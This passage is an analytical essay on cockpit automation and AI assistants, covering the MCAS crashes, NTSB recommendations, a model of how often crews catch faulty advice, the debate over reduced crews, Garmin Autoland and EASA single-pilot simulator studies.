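In service, a faulty sensor produced many more signs. On 29 October 2018, the left angle sensor of Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It did so more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few. All 189 people on board died.

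Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several activations they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches. He then switched the trim back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he switched it off again. The crew completed three checklists and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand.

In November 2018, the FAA ordered that the signs of a faulty angle sensor be added to the aircraft's flight manual, along with an instruction to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar sensor fault just after take-off. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim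 inputs about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that the switches were on again. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none, including the crew that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. That crew recognised the problem only after several activations. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in an NTSB announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it doesn't establish how well they performed. It does show that Boeing had tested a much easier problem than the one the crews faced. The shaking control column, which warns of a stall, was especially misleading because pilots learn to respond to that warning by lowering the nose, and the software was already doing that.

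### What changed afterwards

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reconsider its assumptions about the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into its rules. The board also wanted standards for diagnostic tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts appear, and a requirement to install such tools.

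The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. Pilots must now train in a simulator before they fly the aircraft. Previously, those who already flew older 737s needed only a short computer course. In December 2020, Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification, including how it handles human factors.

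The repair therefore relied mainly on design changes to make the failure rarer and less severe, and on training to address the remaining risk. The diagnostic tools that the NTSB asked for would do some of what AI assistants are now proposed to do. Such a tool might well have helped the Lion Air crew. But its maker would have to say what a crew will do when the tool identifies the wrong failure, and if it tested pilots on wrong advice with nothing else going on, it could repeat Boeing's mistake.

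### A simple model

The effect of these assumptions is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an assistant has serious failures at a rate *f*. The crew detects a failure in time with probability *d*, and having detected it, copes unaided with probability *c*. Harm occurs if the crew misses the failure, or notices it but can't cope:

harm rate = f × [(1 − d) + d(1 − c)]

This simplifies to f × (1 − dc). "Harm" here means a failure that the crew doesn't deal with, which need not be a crash. The values below are invented, with *f* set at 1 in 100,000 flight hours, or 10 per million:

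| | d | c | Harm per million flight hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.45 | – |
| Better unaided skill | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.09 | −25% |
| Better detection | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.69 | −52% |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.30 | −79% |

At the starting values, the crew misses 10 of every 100 failures and fails to cope with about 5 more. Perfect unaided skill would still leave the 10 missed failures, so it could cut harm by only 31 per cent.

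Detection is not always the better skill to train. It comes out ahead in the table mostly because it had more room to improve. One extra percentage point of *d* reduces harm by almost the same amount as one extra point of *c*, and *c* would matter more if pilots had lost much of their planning skill or if the assistant usually failed by going blank.

The starting value of *d* may also be optimistic, since most of the pilots given only recommendations in the diversion study by Zhang and colleagues overlooked the traffic. Any value is also hard to justify, because supporting a figure of 99 per cent takes about 300 tests without a failure.

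Suppose a regulator allowed this kind of harm only once in 10 million flight hours. With *f* at 1 in 100,000, the crew would have to deal with 99 per cent of failures, which would require *d* and *c* to be about 0.995 each. No experiment on advice has found detection close to that level. Making the assistant fail a tenth as often would cut harm by nine-tenths whatever the values of *d* and *c*, provided that using it didn't change them. This is the simplest argument for improving the design first, though *f* is hard to estimate for a learned model whose errors nobody can list.

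### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the harm that the assistant prevents. If it prevented two harmful outcomes per million hours and caused 1.45, it would still be worth installing. This benefit matters when deciding whether to install the assistant, even though it can be left out of a comparison of training methods.

The model also treats *d* and *c* as fixed, but using the assistant may change both. If *d* fell to 0.70 and *c* to 0.85 after several years, the harm rate would rise to 4.05 per million hours, nearly three times the starting figure, and the same assistant would now cause more harm than it prevented. A more reliable assistant could make this worse by giving pilots fewer reasons to check it.

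The model also omits the good advice that crews would reject if training made them too suspicious. Like the earlier comparison of absent and wrong assistants, it treats every missed failure as harmful. Finally, a single average hides differences between failures. A crew might detect nearly every familiar error but very few errors in an unforeseen event, when it most needs to detect them.

### The unions' case for the crew

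Pilots' unions want the crew to keep the final decision. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents unions across Europe, and IFALPA is the international federation of airline pilots' associations. Their 2025 joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, argues that an AI system should present options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it chose them and how confident it is. The pilot should choose, start any action and be able to override the system.

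ECA and IFALPA's main argument is that AI is weakest where pilots are most useful. Outside the conditions it was built for, a system may stop responding or make up a solution without making this clear, whereas an experienced pilot can draw on intuition and creativity. The two groups therefore want pilots trained in critical thinking and decision-making under stress, as well as in how to use AI. They oppose promoting trust in AI for its own sake, and they consider systems whose reasoning nobody can trace unsuitable for safety work.

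Pilots trained to handle unforeseen events without the assistant would be an independent backup for it. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which campaigns against smaller crews, makes a similar comparison between pilots and equipment. In The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*, it argues that an airliner has two engines, two generators and two hydraulic systems in case one fails, and that it should have two pilots for the same reason.

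The comparison with a second engine works well for two pilots when one of them falls ill. It is less convincing for a crew and its assistant, because pilots' unaided skills might weaken when the assistant works well, while a second engine isn't weakened by the first. The pilots may also get their picture of the situation from the assistant they are supposed to check. Presenting options instead of one answer may not restore their independence, since the software in the diversion study already recommended up to three airports.

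The unions can reply that these are reasons to train crews better and to support pilots' own reasoning, and that an imperfect backup is still useful. The crew may be the only backup in an event that no designer foresaw, as when the Qantas crew had to fix their own landing calculation. MCAS was designed to solve a handling problem, and pilots had to deal with its failure.

### The case for design and automatic backup

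Those who put design first can point out that pilots' skills fade between simulator sessions, while a software protection works the same way on every aircraft. Engineers can also test the protection thousands of times, whereas a pilot would tire and learn to expect the surprise. The NTSB notes a general view among experts that design should limit the consequences of human error, which implies that nobody should expect training to eliminate it.

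Design can also eliminate a particular mistake. If the aircraft passed the effects of each failure directly to the landing calculation, the pilots in the exercise with the weakened brakes would have no error to catch. Such a design prevents that error more reliably than practice does, but it does not address errors the designers never considered.

Airbus has gone further and explored whether design could make up for an absent pilot. Under its proposal, called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off, climb, descent and landing. Airbus says in The Independent that this would give pilots a better balance of work and rest on long flights. Airlines would also no longer need the third pilot that some of those flights now carry so that the others can sleep. In *Aeromedical concerns about extended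 minimum crew operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) mention both longer sleep and cost-effectiveness as reasons for the idea.

The safety argument has some merit, since a rested pilot may land better than a tired one. But it depends on equipment that can do what the resting pilot would have done. In a paper to the ICAO Assembly, IFALPA accepts that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but denies that it can compensate for removing one of the pilots. Unions have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, and manufacturers and airlines have an interest in cutting costs, so neither side's motives show who is right.

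### Emergency autoland

One automatic backup, Garmin's Autoland, is already in service, though in private and business aircraft. In an emergency, it takes over, chooses an airport, flies there, radios air traffic control, lands and stops the engines. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. Regulators first certified it in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

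On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop with two pilots and no passengers, suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on their oxygen masks and the Garmin Emergency Autoland system engaged by itself. The system flew the plane to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

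Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, but both pilots were conscious. The operator said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. Another factor was that they couldn't give the system only some of the tasks and do the rest themselves. They watched it throughout and were ready to take over.

The landing is good evidence that the system can work in a real emergency with difficult weather. But one success is little evidence of how often it would fail, and this wasn't a test of the system with nobody able to step in, because the pilots and the automation were each other's backup. Autoland also deals with a narrower problem than an AI assistant does. It can land a working aircraft when its pilots can't, but it would be much harder to build a system that could land one with damaged controls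 or choose between two poor diversion airports for a sick passenger.

### EASA's study of one pilot at the controls

The best evidence on whether design can replace a second pilot comes from research that EASA commissioned from NLR, DLR and others. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment with nine two-pilot crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each captain left the cockpit as if to rest, and the other pilot flew alone until events required calling the captain back.

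In one exercise, a passenger fell ill on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew reported that he was worse, then better, then critical. Meanwhile Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport, closed because of wind. The lone pilots did not find this very hard, giving it a median rating of 3 out of 10 for mental demand. But one of them chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. The captain of another crew made the same mistake after returning to the cockpit. Both crews eventually chose an open airport.

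According to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), the two pilots discovered the lone pilot's error only when they went through FORDEC together. This is encouraging evidence for using a second pilot as a check, but nine crews are too few to show how often such a check succeeds. The error is another reason not to treat low workload as evidence of safety.

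Returning captains were supposed to wait 15 minutes before acting or helping to decide, because people are often groggy after sleep. Five of the nine broke this rule in the medical exercise, though they hadn't actually slept. Rutten and colleagues note that the grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Assuming that a tired captain will wait before stepping in during an emergency seems no safer than Boeing's assumptions about the MAX.

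In a separate experiment in an A320 simulator, 80 per cent of the crews reported high levels of fatigue while one pilot was flying alone. Crews handled an engine fire about equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, but the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire began. The researchers found no equipment that could detect an incapacitated pilot as well as a colleague can, and no adequate substitute for one pilot checking another's decisions. In an older simulation, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was incapacitated.

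Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety with one pilot instead of two in the cruise "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this conclusion for present cockpits and turned its rulemaking towards advanced equipment for two-pilot crews. It said a future "smart cockpit" might permit new ways of operating, but only after the technology had proved beneficial in normal two-pilot flying. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for some years.

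Manufacturers can fairly reply that a failure to demonstrate equal safety doesn't prove that one pilot is less safe, and that the researchers did not have access to all the systems and procedures the industry was planning. The study is therefore better evidence about present cockpits than about future ones. But the manufacturers are asking for the change, so they should supply the missing evidence.

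### Evidence that would decide the dispute

Researchers would have to test training and design in the same way. They could give some crews extra practice and others an improved assistant, perhaps with an independent program that checks its advice, and compare both groups with crews that have neither. All the crews should first have used an assistant for months. An outside team should write the errors used in the test and hide them from the designers and instructors, who could otherwise prepare for them.

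If the improved design caught the familiar errors and only the trained crews caught the new ones, the unions would be right about unforeseen events, and airlines would need both safeguards. If crews missed most of the new errors despite the training, a safety case could not count on them to detect bad advice, even if they flew well without the assistant. The assistant would have to be more reliable, or its advice less critical to safety.

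To study smaller crews, researchers could repeat the A350 exercises with the industry's planned equipment, comparing a lone pilot with two pilots who also have it. If only the lone pilot had it, the equipment would look like a substitute for a colleague, even though two pilots might gain just as much from it. Automatic backups need tests with faulty sensors and damaged aircraft, because a fault that disables the assistant could also disable the backup.

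An applicant can treat the two kinds of failure differently. When an assistant goes blank, nearly every crew will notice, so the applicant can count on the unaided skill the airline has measured. When it gives plausible but wrong advice, the cautious course is to set *d* at zero, rating the failure as if nobody would catch it, and to raise it only as far as tests with experienced users support.
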